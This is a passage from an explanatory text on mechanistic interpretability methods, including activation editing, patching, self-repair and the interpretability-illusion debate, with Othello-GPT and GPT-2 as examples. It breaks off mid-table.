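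Baldwin tested layers with a more drastic edit, which overwrote the whole stream after one layer. A linear probe turns the stream's 512 numbers into 192 scores, three for each square, and a matrix called the pseudo-inverse approximately reverses this. Baldwin chose the scores for a complete board from another game and used the matrix to turn them into the new stream, which lost any information that the probe doesn't capture. In roughly 28,000 such edits, the network put the least probability on illegal moves when the edit came after layer 4 or 5, while the probe was most accurate at layer 6. The board mostly reverted to the true one after an edit in an early layer, and editing a late layer destroyed work that the network had already done on the moves.

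Features that the network uses to build the board behave differently. Baldwin trained a probe for whose turn it was and added its "Black to play" direction after layer 1. The board features did not change immediately, but later layers rebuilt most of the board from the other player's side. The network then gave high probability to nearly all the right moves and to two illegal ones. The best layer for an edit therefore depends on where the network computes the feature and where it uses it.

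### A probe with separate parts for squares and colours

A linear probe treats "D5 is mine" and "D5 is yours" as unrelated directions, and likewise "D5 is mine" and "D6 is mine". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe in which these directions share parts. It learns a vector $r_s$ for each square, a vector $f_c$ for each of the three states, and a linear map $M$ that turns the stream $h$ into a matrix $B$. The score for square $s$ being in state $c$ is

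$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top B f_c, \qquad B = M(h).$$

With 52-dimensional square vectors and two-dimensional state vectors, this probe has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probe, and is about as accurate.

To change a square from state $c$ to state $c'$, Lee and colleagues computed the corresponding change in the matrix and converted it back into a change in the stream with the pseudo-inverse $M^+$:

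$$\Delta B = r_s\,(f_{c'} - f_c)^\top, \qquad z = M^+(\Delta B), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}.$$

The researchers applied the edit at the latest move in every layer, for 1,000 held-out positions. They flipped or erased discs and kept only edits that changed the set of legal moves. They counted a move as predicted if its probability exceeded 1%, which is stricter than ranking the moves because newly legal moves must get non-negligible probability. The average number of errors was close to zero for both this probe and ordinary linear probes, and it stayed close to zero when they edited several squares at once by adding the changes together.

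The researchers tried ten strengths $\alpha$, from 0.25 to 2.5, for every test position, and every combination of strengths when they edited several squares. If the reported errors come from the best strength in each position, they show only that some strength works for each position, and no single setting may work for all of them.

The experiment also can't show that the network stores squares and colours separately. The new probe implies nearly the same directions as the linear probe, so both edits change the stream in nearly the same way, and both succeed. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network stores them separately.

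### Activation patching

In all these edits, the researcher constructs the new value, and it may be one that the network never produces. Activation patching takes the value from a real run on another input. *PatchLens* (2026) breaks the method into three runs:

1. Run the network on a source input and save its activations.
2. Run it on a target input, which differs from the source in some small way, and record the output.
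3. Run it on the target input again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one from the source run and let the rest of the computation proceed.

If the output shifts towards the output for the source input, the copied activation carries information that distinguishes the two inputs, and the rest of the network uses it. Researchers usually repeat the test across many layers, positions and pairs of inputs.

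To compare results across pairs, they rescale the effect. With $m$ for some measure of the output, such as the difference between two logits, the normalised effect is

$$e = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{target}}}{m_{\text{source}} - m_{\text{target}}}.$$

The ratio is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if the patch fully reproduces the source's output on that measure. In mediation analysis, the numerator is the natural indirect effect through the copied activation, and the denominator is the total effect of changing the input.

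### A pair of records that differ in one legal move

The records D3, E3, F4, G5 and C4, E3, F4, G5 differ only in the first move. After either one, it is Black's turn, White holds E3, E5, F4 and G5, and Black holds D4, D5 and E4. Black also holds D3 after the first record and C4 after the second.

Black can play E2, F2, G4, F5, E6 or F6 in both positions. The only difference in legal moves is that Black can also play F3 when the disc is on D3, because F3 then brackets E3. A patch from the source D3, E3, F4, G5 into the target C4, E3, F4, G5 should therefore add F3 and leave the other six moves unchanged.

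Suppose the network gives legal moves a logit of 10 and illegal moves a logit of 0, and the measure is $z_{F3} - z_{G4}$. This difference is 0 for the source and −10 for the target. If a patch raises the target's difference to −4, the normalised effect is 0.6. If the measure were the probability of F3 instead, the normalised effect would be only about 0.02.

The table shows what should happen to F3 if the network computes its moves from the board.

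| Copied from the source run | Normalised effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stream at the first move, before layer 1 | 1 | The run becomes identical to the source run |
| Stream at the last move, before layer 1 | 0 | The last move is G5 in both records |
| Stream at the last move, after the last layer | 1 | The output is computed from this vector alone |
| Features for D3 at the last move, in a middle layer | 1 | F3 now brackets E3 |
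| Features for C4 at the last move, in a middle layer | 0 | No legal move depends on C4 |
| Features for E3 at the last move, in a middle layer | 0 | They have the same value in both runs |

The first three results hold for any transformer, whatever features it has. The informative rows are D3 and C4, which test whether the network's choice depends on the right disc. Copying one disc's features may have to be repeated in several layers, for the same reason as the edits above.

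The E3 row shows a limit of patching. F3 is legal only because E3 is white, but patching between these two records can't reveal this. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching traces only the difference between the two inputs. Testing E3 would require another pair of records, in which E3 changes and D3 does not.

### Patching in both directions

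The researcher can also copy activations from the run where F3 is illegal into the run where it is legal. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and the direction in the table above denoising. Denoising tests whether the copied activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether the original activation was necessary to maintain it, so the two can give different results.

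F3 has one line, which requires two discs in the right state, so it behaves like an "and". C6 in the position after C4, C5 has two lines, either of which is enough, so it behaves like an "or". Suppose that the second input of each pair lacks both discs, or both lines, and that the researcher copies only one of the two features:

| Structure | Copy one feature into the run where the move is illegal | Copy one feature into the run where the move is legal |
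|---|---|---|
| "And" (F3, two discs needed) | The move stays out | The move drops out |
| "Or" (C6, either line enough) | The move appears | The move stays in |

Noising therefore finds both parts of an "and", and denoising finds both parts of an "or". Someone who patches in only one direction may wrongly conclude that a disc or a line has no influence.

Denoising can also succeed by copying a single feature. If the network has one for "F3 is legal", copying its value from a run where F3 is legal restores the move, even though the board features still describe a position where F3 is illegal. This shows that later layers use the feature, but not that the network can compute it without the board features in an ordinary run, because the copied value already reflected the discs in the source run.

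### Patching along a single path

Copying an activation normally changes everything in later layers that depends on it. Path patching restricts the change to one connection. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes it as extending activation patching to the edges of the computational graph, which are the connections between components.

Two invented networks show what this adds. In both, $f$ is a feature that is 1 when F3 is legal and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is a later neuron whose activation equals $f$:

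$$\text{mediated:}\quad z_{F3} = 8n; \qquad\qquad \text{corrected:}\quad z_{F3} = 10f - 2n.$$

In the mediated network, the feature acts only through the neuron. In the corrected network, the feature raises the logit directly and the neuron slightly offsets this increase, as the last-layer neurons that lower the logits of legal moves may do. Copying $f = 1$ into the target run raises the logit by 8 in both networks, so ordinary patching can't distinguish them.

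To isolate the direct path, the researcher changes only the copy of $f$ that the final linear map reads and holds $n$ at its value from the target run. To isolate the path through the neuron, the researcher recomputes the neuron's output from the source's $f$, puts the new output into the target run, and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Path from $f$ to the logit of F3 | Mediated | Corrected |
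|---|---|---|
| All paths | 8 | 8 |
| Direct | 0 | 10 |
| Through $n$ | 8 | −2 |

The effects add up here because both networks are linear. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large pieces, such as the whole stream at one layer, then moving to single components and then to paths.

They also warn that the logit difference can rise just because the patch damages the network, since damage pushes all logits closer together and so moves $z_{F3} - z_{G4}$ from −10 towards 0. Checking the individual logits can help detect this, and so can patching from an unrelated input, which should cause similar damage without adding F3 in particular.

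### A patching experiment on a trained language model

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, a study of tic-tac-toe, Nagar and Tan (2026) used an unrelated input as a control. They trained small language models by reinforcement learning, rewarding legal and best moves given in the required format. They then patched the best model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, using 100 pairs of boards that differ only in the location of one of the opponent's pieces. Each board has a single best move, which differs between the two boards in a pair.

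The researchers copied the whole residual stream from a source board, one layer at a time, at the position where the model gives its answer. They then counted how often the model played the best move for the source board.

| Patch | Best move for the source board, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Layer 25 of 28, from the paired board | 66 |
| Layer 25 of 28, from a random board | 12 |
| Layers 13, 17 and 21, from the paired board | No change from unpatched |

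The figure of 66 is close to the highest we could expect, which is about 72. The unpatched model found the best move for the target board in 72 of the 100 pairs. If it is about as good on the source boards, even a perfect transfer would produce their best moves only about 72 times. With the unpatched figure of 10 as the baseline, the normalised effect is (66 − 10) / (72 − 10), or about 0.9.

The result of the random-board control is ambiguous. In their appendix, Nagar and Tan seem to describe the 12 as cases in which the model played the random board's own move. If so, the vector at layer 25 can't hold a finished decision, since that would carry over from any board. The last three layers must still combine the vector with information from the rest of the prompt. If the 12 instead refers to cases in which the model played the paired board's best move, it is about what chance would produce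 on a nine-square board.

Nagar and Tan conclude that the model makes its decision in the late layers. The patch at layer 25 supports only the weaker claim that most of the information that determines the move has reached the answer position by then. Copying the whole stream after layer 28 would give the source's output in any model. The lack of an effect at layers 13, 17 and 21 doesn't rule out a role for those layers, because later attention heads could still read the target board from other positions in the prompt.

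They also tested the feature for whose turn it is, which reinforcement learning had made less prominent in the middle layers. The patching pairs can't test this feature because the same player moves on both boards. Instead, they added multiples of the average difference between the activations for X to move and for O to move at each of six layers. The model never switched from one player's moves to the other's, while random vectors of the same length as the added ones disrupted its output when they were very large. This direction alone does not control which player's moves the model chooses, at least at the strengths and layers they tried.

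The patch at layer 25 can't identify any such feature because it copies every feature in the stream at once, including the discs, the legality of each move, the preference among legal moves and any information the model never uses. The paper also outlines a narrower patch that replaces only a chosen group of sparse autoencoder units.

For a feature that is a direction $w$, the researcher can copy only the part of the source stream $h_s$ that lies along it:

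$$\tilde h = h + \frac{w \cdot h_s - w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w.$$

Even this doesn't always single out the feature that the network uses. In the invented network with a used copy $u$ and an idle copy $v$, copying along $u$ has a normalised effect of 1 and copying along $v$ has an effect of 0, but copying along the probe's direction, which mixes the two, also has an effect of 1. A later section describes how such patches can create misleading effects.

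## When do these tests give the wrong answer?

Tests that remove, edit or patch a feature may each show no effect for a real cause, or a large effect for a feature that the network does not use in ordinary runs.

### Causes that show no effect

Networks often recover from an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. Researchers call this self-repair, and Rushing and Nanda study it in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). The compensation appeared even in models trained without dropout, a method that might seem to explain it because it switches off random parts of the network during training and so rewards the network for coping without them.

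Suppose a legality feature $f$ adds 6 to the logit of C6 and a later neuron $g$ adds 4. When $f$ is missing, $g$ adds 8 instead.

| Intervention | Logit of C6 | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| Remove $f$ | 8 | 2 |
| Remove $g$ | 6 | 4 |
| Remove $f$, hold $g$ at its ordinary output | 4 | 6 |
| Remove both | 0 | 10 |

Ordinary ablation makes $f$ look like a minor influence, but ablating $f$ with $g$ frozen shows that $f$ contributes 6 points. Joint ablation also reveals the compensation. The falls from ablating $f$ and $g$ separately add up to 6 points, while ablating them together causes a fall of 10. The 4-point difference is the amount $g$ made up for when only $f$ was ablated.

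Both methods require the researcher to pick a candidate for $g$ from thousands of neurons. To find one, the researcher can record how much each later component adds to the logit in an ordinary run, then remove $f$ and look for components whose contribution has risen. There may be only a few, since *The Hydra Effect* finds that ablating one layer usually affects only a few later ones.

Freezing everything after $f$ avoids the search and works if $f$ writes directly to the logit, but it hides any influence that runs through later neurons. In the mediated network of the previous section, where $z_{F3} = 8n$ and the neuron $n$ copies the feature, freezing $n$ makes a real cause appear to have no effect. Freezing only the suspected backup is safer.

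Some apparent repair happens without any backup. *The Hydra Effect* also reports that late MLP layers lower the score of the most likely token. Suppose the last layer of a network takes 30% off every logit it receives, so that a logit of 10 for C6 becomes 7. If a researcher removes a feature worth 4 points, the last layer receives 6 and reduces it to 4.2, so the final logit falls by 2.8 instead of 4. The drop is smaller because the last layer subtracts less from a smaller logit, not because the network has recomputed whether C6 is legal. The last-layer neurons in Othello-GPT that lower the logits of legal moves could have this effect. A researcher can check by lowering the logit by 4 directly, just before the last layer, without changing any legality feature. If the final logit still falls by only 2.8, the cause is suppression and not a second source of information about legality.

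A feature's effects along different routes can also cancel. Aaron Mueller's *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) discusses what counterfactual tests overlook. The symmetric network from the discussion of overdetermination provides an example. With both lines for C6 present, removing the column feature $c$ lowers $n_1$ from 2 to 1 and $n_2$ from 1 to 0. The first change alone would lower the logit by 10 and the second alone would raise it by 10, so together they leave it unchanged. Testing one connection at a time shows that $c$ affects $n_1$ and that $n_1$ affects the logit, but testing $c$ directly against the logit shows no effect. All of these measurements are correct, but it would be a mistake to infer from the single connections that removing $c$ changes the logit.

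### Layers that undo each other in ordinary runs

Compensation can also occur in undamaged networks. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream of language models. In five of seven model families, each layer's vector tended to point partly against that of the layer just before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. This effect was absent at the start of training and grew over time. It did not appear between layers further apart.

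To check whether the next layer was reacting to the earlier one, the researchers rescaled the earlier layer's contribution from zero to twice its normal size. The next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion. When they removed the contribution altogether, the next layer's vector reversed and pointed in the direction of the missing contribution. Ablating a whole layer would therefore understate what it does. Patrawala and colleagues caution that such extreme settings put the model in states it never enters in normal use, and that the reversal may come from a different mechanism than the correction in normal use.

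The correction varies by direction. Among the directions that a layer writes most strongly, the next layer cancels a change almost completely along some and amplifies it by about half along others. A small edit to one feature might therefore vanish within a layer, while the same edit to another feature grows. It is unknown how far this applies to game-playing networks, because Patrawala and colleagues studied only language models. Two of the model families they studied, GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi, did not show the effect.

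When an edit has no effect, researchers tend to make it stronger. Patrawala and colleagues cite work in which steering language models required setting a feature to as much as ten times its highest observed value, and they suggest the reason may be that layers undo the edit. But a stronger edit can easily produce an effect from a feature that has none in ordinary runs.

### Values the network never produces

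In the invented network, the legality feature $u$ is 0 or 1, and the logit of C6 is $10u$. Setting $u$ to 1.5 gives a logit of 15, which raises C6's probability from 20% to 97% in the position with five legal moves. Someone who tried only that value might conclude that the feature represents a preference for C6, not just its legality. But $u$ is never 1.5 in an ordinary run, so the result shows how the final map extrapolates.

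A strong enough edit can also change a move's logit directly. The final linear map computes the C6 logit from the stream's component along one direction, and almost any vector has some component along that direction. Random directions typically have a cosine similarity of 0.035, so a random vector about 29 times as long as one pointing exactly the right way would change the logit by about as much, up or down. An edit meant to encode "D5 is mine" could therefore raise the F5 logit even if no later layer computed that F5 brackets a white disc.

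Two checks distinguish an edit that writes directly to the F5 logit from one that changes the network's representation of D5. If the edit still raises F5 when the researcher freezes every later layer, it writes to the logit directly. Such an edit will also raise F5 on every board, whereas a real change to D5 should raise F5 on some boards and different squares on others. The Othello edits pass the second check, since the same vector produced the right moves across 1,000 varied positions. However, a feature that represents the legality of a single move may normally work by writing directly to the logit. For that kind of feature, the question is whether it takes the edited value in ordinary runs.

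Another response is to trace circuits without patching, and He et al. give off-distribution activations and self-repair as reasons for doing so. They start from a logit and split it into the contributions of earlier dictionary features, which is nearly exact for attention outputs once the attention weights are fixed. For an MLP neuron, they use an approximation that holds fixed the factor by which the neuron scales its input and divides the input among the features that supplied it. Suppose a neuron passes on positive inputs and blocks negative ones. If its input is 0.2 and one feature contributes 1 to that input, the approximation credits the feature with 1, but removing the feature would switch the neuron off and lower its activation by only 0.2. The method avoids off-distribution activations because it analyzes only those the network actually produced. It doesn't test what would happen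 if they changed, so it cannot replace an intervention when the claim is causal.

### An effect from two directions that do nothing

A patch can give the wrong answer even when its values stay within those that real runs produce. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that copying one direction of an activation can affect the output through a route that the network does not normally use.

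Two neurons in an MLP are enough to derive it. Neuron $a$ is 1 when C6 is legal and 0 when it is not, but nothing reads it. Neuron $b$ would add 20 to the logit of C6 for each unit of activation, but it is 0 on every input. The real legality feature $u$ bypasses this MLP in the residual stream, so that

$$z_{C6} = 10u + 0 \cdot a + 20b.$$

Makelov and colleagues call a direction like $a$ causally disconnected and one like $b$ dormant. In ordinary runs the MLP adds nothing to the logit. Now take a source run where C6 is legal, with $(a, b) = (1, 0)$, and a target run where it is illegal, with $(a, b) = (0, 0)$. The researcher copies only the part along $w = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}(1, 1)$:

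$$(0,0) + \big[\,w\cdot(1,0) - w\cdot(0,0)\,\big]\,w = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,(1,1) = \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12\right).$$

Neuron $b$ is now at one half, so the MLP adds 10 and C6 gets the logit of a legal move, although $u$ is still 0.

| Copied from the run where C6 is legal | $(a, b)$ afterwards | Logit of C6 |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (1, 0) | 0 |
| $b$ | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Both neurons | (1, 0) | 0 |
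| The part along $w$ | (½, ½) | 10 |
| $u$ | (0, 0) | 10 |

The patch also works in reverse. Copying from an illegal run into a legal one gives $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, which subtracts 10 and removes the move. Every swap has the result we would expect if $w$ stored the legality of C6, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%.

The two runs differ only in $a$. Copying along $w$ spreads that difference over both neurons, and the share that lands on $b$ affects the network's output. For a direction at angle $\theta$ to the $a$ axis, that share is $\cos\theta\sin\theta$, which is largest at 45 degrees. Makelov and colleagues prove more generally that an equal mix of the two directions gives the strongest effect. An algorithm that searches for the direction with the largest effect will therefore tend to find the mixture.

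Such pairs should be easy to find. The MLP in each layer of Othello-GPT has 2,048 neurons and writes to a stream of 512 numbers, so at least 1,536 dimensions of its activity have no effect on the rest of the network. Some of these dimensions will still vary with the information in the stream, because the neurons take the stream as input. Makelov and colleagues expect the illusion in most MLPs between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it.

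### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, using the task from Li and Janson's ablations, in which the model names which of two people receives something. Earlier work had found that a feature for the order of the two names reaches late attention heads through the residual stream, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect on the output. They searched for a direction in that MLP and in the residual stream after it, then patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the names.

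The table gives the average reduction in the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. At 0%, the patch leaves the average difference unchanged, and above 100%, the wrong name tends to have the higher logit.

| Copied | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction, without its unread part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

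In the MLP, one direction has a far larger effect than the whole activation that contains it, and most of that effect disappears when the part of the direction that later layers don't read is removed. Neither happens in the residual stream. Every part of the stream is read by at least one later head, so the researchers counted as unread whatever the three most important heads don't read. After they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, the search found a direction with an even stronger effect, so finding such a direction is not evidence of what the MLP learned.

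They found the same pattern with factual recall. In a larger GPT-2, copying the activation along one direction could make the model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and the effect vanished when they removed the unread part of that direction. They therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, which every component has to write to, and confirming any direction with evidence besides its effect on the output.

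### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the word "illusion" and to the test. Several of them had developed distributed alignment search.

Wu and colleagues' main technical argument uses a toy network that Makelov and colleagues invented. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Both sides agree that $h_3$ carries the signal. Patching $h_3$ from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ changes the output to 5. When Wu and colleagues removed the part of the $h_3$ direction that does not affect the output, leaving $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, the patch gave only 1.8. This removes 80% of the change, so the test wrongly rejects the $h_3$ direction.

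That result depends on the length of the remaining vector. Patching along a direction uses a vector of length 1, and if the remainder is rescaled to length 1, the output is 5 again. (Wu and colleagues expect the loss to grow with rescaling, but rescaling makes it smaller.) But rescaling does not fix the test in the toy network. The output depends only on the component along $(0, 2, 1)$, so the remainder of the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)$ also points along $(0, 2, 1)$ and also gives 5. The test accepts both directions with rescaling and penalises the genuine one more without it, so the toy network can't settle the dispute.

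The real experiments are more informative, and some objections to them are stronger than others. Wu and colleagues point out that the MLP patch made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find any structure. They add that the percentage in the table can mislead, since moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50% in logit difference. But GPT-2's average logit difference is 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and cutting it by 46.7% lowers the odds to about 6.5 to 1, so the patch has a real effect even though it seldom changes the answer.

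Their criticism of the factual experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on that pair. With only one pair, a search can easily find a direction that makes the network return the other answer, regardless of what facts the network stores. The experiment with names avoids this flaw because its test sentences used new names and templates.

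What remains is a disagreement over description. The formula for the invented MLP can equally be written

$$z_{C6} = 10u + 10(a+b) - 10(a-b).$$

On this reading, the MLP has two legality features, $a+b$ and $a-b$, which are both 1 when C6 is legal and whose effects always cancel. Copying along $w$ changes the first feature but not the second. Wu and colleagues see such structure as a fact about the network's geometry that interpretability methods should find. Makelov and colleagues accept that it is possible, but think it is implausible that strong features would cancel exactly in one MLP after another.

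The choice between the two descriptions matters less than it seems for what causes the move, because on either one the MLP as a whole adds nothing to C6 in an ordinary run. The patch shows that someone could control the move through the MLP, but not that the network does. The two sides also agree that the name feature is in the residual stream after layer 8. Copying one direction there flipped the answer in about 70% of cases for Wu and colleagues and 74.8% for Makelov and colleagues.

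The board edits in Othello-GPT are less prone to this problem than the searches are. They act on the residual stream, along directions found by probes. A probe learns from what varies, so one trained on $a$ and $b$ would put all its weight on $a$, and an edit along $a$ alone does nothing. The risk returns when researchers choose a direction because it has the effect they hoped for.

### Maps that can fit anything

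So far, a feature has been a neuron or a direction. Causal abstraction, which asks whether swaps inside a network match swaps in a readable algorithm, does not require this. It allows any reversible translation between activations and the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the translation, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. Their theorem has five assumptions:

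- The possible inputs can be listed, as game records can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- Every layer has at least one activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The translation alone can produce a perfect match between the algorithm and the network. Every game record gives a different activation, so a big enough lookup table can recover the record from the activation and assign whatever value the algorithm's variable would have, such as "C6 is legal along the column". After a swap, the table needs an activation that stands for the new combination of values. The third assumption guarantees that some activation makes the network output exactly what the algorithm predicts, so the table can use that one. The same method would give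 a perfect match for an algorithm that never considers columns.

In practice nobody builds the lookup table, so Sutter and colleagues instead trained reversible neural networks as translations for Pythia, a family of language models, on the same task of naming the recipient. The interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The largest model they studied began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer translation had nearly perfect accuracy at every step, including the earlier ones. Linear translations came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, roughly in line with its own performance on the task.

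The choice of translation also affected conclusions about where a network stores something. In a small network that compares pairs of vectors, linear translations could recover the intermediate results from the early layers but not from the third. With nonlinear translations, the difference between layers disappeared.

The theorem guarantees that a perfect translation exists, but that translation may fail on new cases. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the translation's training data, so testing on new material catches at least some empty matches. Restricting the translation to linear maps also helps, but it assumes that the network stores its features linearly, which Sutter and colleagues have no principled way to justify. Even linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy,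 which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

### Nonlinear probes as editing tools

Li and colleagues' first edits to Othello-GPT went through a two-layer probe, so the same worry applies to them. How serious it is depends on what the probe was trained to do. Sutter and colleagues trained their translations to make the network's output correct after a swap. A probe trained that way on Othello could identify the game from the stream, compute the new legal moves, and write an activation that produces them. The edit would then succeed even if the network had no representation of the board.

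Li and colleagues trained their probe only to report the colours of squares, so it could not have learned which moves should follow an edit. Its edits also worked on boards that no game can reach, which is a harder test than new names in a familiar sentence. Later edits using fixed vectors from linear probes worked too. The early result therefore stands, mainly because it generalised well and a simpler method could replace the probe. Without either kind of support, a successful nonlinear edit would be weak evidence that the feature causes the move choice. The natural control is to repeat the whole procedure on an untrained network, where a successful edit could only come from the probe.

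### What each pattern of results allows

In the table, "expected moves" means that after the replacement the network drops and adds the moves that the rules predict it should. The conclusions apply only to the kinds of position tested.

| Predicts legality? | Removing the feature | Replacing its value | Controls | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No effect | No effect | Still none after joint removal, or with suspected backups frozen | The network does not use the feature for this move, though it may keep it for later ones |
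| Yes | No effect | Expected moves | Joint removal does more than the separate removals added together | The feature can cause the move, and another line or component can too |
| Yes | No effect | Expected moves | Copying the whole component does nothing, or the effect needs the unread part | The patch opened a route that the network does not normally use |
| Yes | No effect | Expected moves, only at extreme values | Random vectors of the same length do much the same | The edit overpowers the network, with no evidence of normal use |
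| Yes | Move less likely | No effect | Removing random directions does equal damage | General damage, with no evidence about this feature |
| Yes | Move less likely | No effect | Removing random directions does little | The network needs the feature, which is not enough alone, or later layers undo the replacement |
| Yes | Move more likely | Opposite moves | Random directions do little | The feature is a cause that works against the move |
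| Yes | Any result | Expected moves, through a flexible map | The same map works on an untrained network | The map does the work |
| No | Move less likely | Other changes | Random directions do little | The feature affects the choice but does not represent legality |
| Yes | Move less likely | Expected moves | Values within the normal range, random directions fail, and the result holds in new positions | The feature causes the move choice |

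## Does the feature stand for the board pattern or for the move it promotes?

A feature can pass every test in the table above and still have two plausible names. One of Othello's line patterns, written as a rule, shows why:

> if C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine, then C0 is legal.

(Researchers who study Othello-GPT's neurons letter the rows from A to H and number the columns from 0 to 7, so C0 is on the left edge and the three squares lie on a diagonal. Tournament notation letters the columns instead.)

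Suppose a neuron fires exactly when the three squares are in these states and raises the logit of C0. On the antecedent-side account, a feature stands for the "if" part of a rule, so this neuron stands for the line through D1 and E2. On the consequent-side account, a feature stands for the "then" part, so the neuron stands for C0 being a legal move. Papers on language models call these descriptions input-centric and output-centric.

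Researchers support the antecedent-side label by checking which of many positions make the neuron fire, and the consequent-side label by changing the neuron's value and observing how the output changes. The results can differ because an MLP neuron has separate input weights, which determine when it fires, and output weights, which determine what it adds to the residual stream. Training adjusts both to reduce prediction error, but nothing in the architecture requires them to concern the same squares.

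### A neuron that responds to one square and updates three others

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces L1N421, neuron 421 in layer 1 of Othello-GPT, counting layers from 0. The case study began with a position where a linear probe gave C4 about equal chances of being "mine" or "theirs" before layer 1 and correctly classified it as "theirs" afterward. Most of the shift came from the layer's MLP, and L1N421 supplied about 37% of it.

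The neuron fires when the opponent has just played A4, on the top edge. The vector it adds to the stream points away from "mine" for B4, C4 and D4, the three squares below. As a rule, this is

> if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are theirs.

L1N421 gets its information about A4 partly from the vector for the move itself and partly from a layer-0 neuron that fires when A4 is occupied. Another layer-0 neuron, L0N377, fires when B4 does not appear in the record before A4, and its output keeps L1N421 from firing. Three attention heads in layer 0 carry the information about B4 forward from the earlier move. The note does not trace the mechanism for C4.

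Othello's rules do not guarantee the "then" part. A disc on A4 may flip discs along the top row or a diagonal and leave the column alone. Across 50 games, the neuron behaved as follows:

| B4 and C4 after the opponent plays A4 | Games | L1N421 fires? | "B4 and C4 are theirs" is true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both theirs | 37 | Yes | Yes |
| Both occupied, at least one mine | 7 | Yes | No |
| At least one empty | 6 | No | No |

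The description based on the board pattern fits all 50 games. The neuron's update gives the correct colours for B4 and C4 in 37 of the 44 games in which the neuron fires (84%). In the other seven, the network took longer to settle on the correct colours, but the probes decoded them correctly by layer 4, so the error may never have reached the move choice.

About 60% of the neuron's activation in the original position came from the signal that A4 had just been played, so the note attributes 20–25% of the shift in C4 to the rule. Two other neurons in the layer also respond to A4 and push squares in the same column towards "theirs". These percentages come from adding up contributions along the probe's directions, without ablating or editing any neuron. The "then" part of the rule therefore describes what L1N421 adds to the board features, and the effect of that addition on the next move remains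 unmeasured.

### The same disagreement about frogs

Philosophers of mind disagree in a similar way about what an animal's internal states represent. In teleosemantics, a state's content depends on what natural selection shaped certain mechanisms to do. The usual example is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in the wild are mostly insects. The frog also snaps at a lead pellet if an experimenter rolls one past.

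Karen Neander's *A Mark of the Mental* (2017) develops a producer-based theory, in which what a state represents depends on the mechanism that produces it. Selection shaped the frog's visual system to respond to small, dark, moving things, so the state represents something small, dark and moving, which is correct for the pellet. Ruth Millikan's *Biosemantics* (1989) bases what the state represents on the mechanisms that consume it. Snapping and swallowing help the frog only if the object is food, so the state represents food and misrepresents the pellet.

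Training plays the role in a network that selection plays in organisms. On a producer-based theory, L1N421 represents that the opponent has just played A4 above two occupied squares. This is correct in all 44 games, and the mistake in seven of them lies in how the network uses the information. On a consumer-based theory, the neuron represents that the squares below belong to the opponent, because later layers can use its output successfully only if they do. The neuron is then wrong in those seven games. Both descriptions fit the games and everything else the note measured.

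An output-centric description is similar to the consequent-side account but not identical. It gives the response to a state, while Millikan's theory assigns the state the condition under which that response succeeds. For L1N421 the two are easy to translate into each other, since pushing C4 towards "theirs" succeeds when C4 is theirs. They differ more for neurons that lower the logits of legal moves.

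### Why ordinary games rarely separate the accounts

Whenever the neuron for the D1–E2 line fires in an ordinary game, the line is on the board and C0 is legal, so both labels are true. The labels differ only when the neuron doesn't fire. Suppose that C0 is legal in 1,000 positions, and that the line is present and the neuron fires in the same 200 of them. As a predictor of the line, the neuron has an F1 of 1. As a predictor of whether C0 is legal, it has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33.

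For a feature that fires when any line makes C0 legal, even this difference disappears. In Othello, "some line ends at C0" and "C0 is legal" are the same condition, so ordinary games can't separate them, no matter how many are used. The table shows three comparisons that can help, for three kinds of feature.

| Comparison | Detects the D1–E2 line | Detects any Othello line for C0 | Tracks whether C0 is a legal move |
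|---|---|---|---|
| C0 is legal along D1–E2, then only along another line | Changes | Same | Same |
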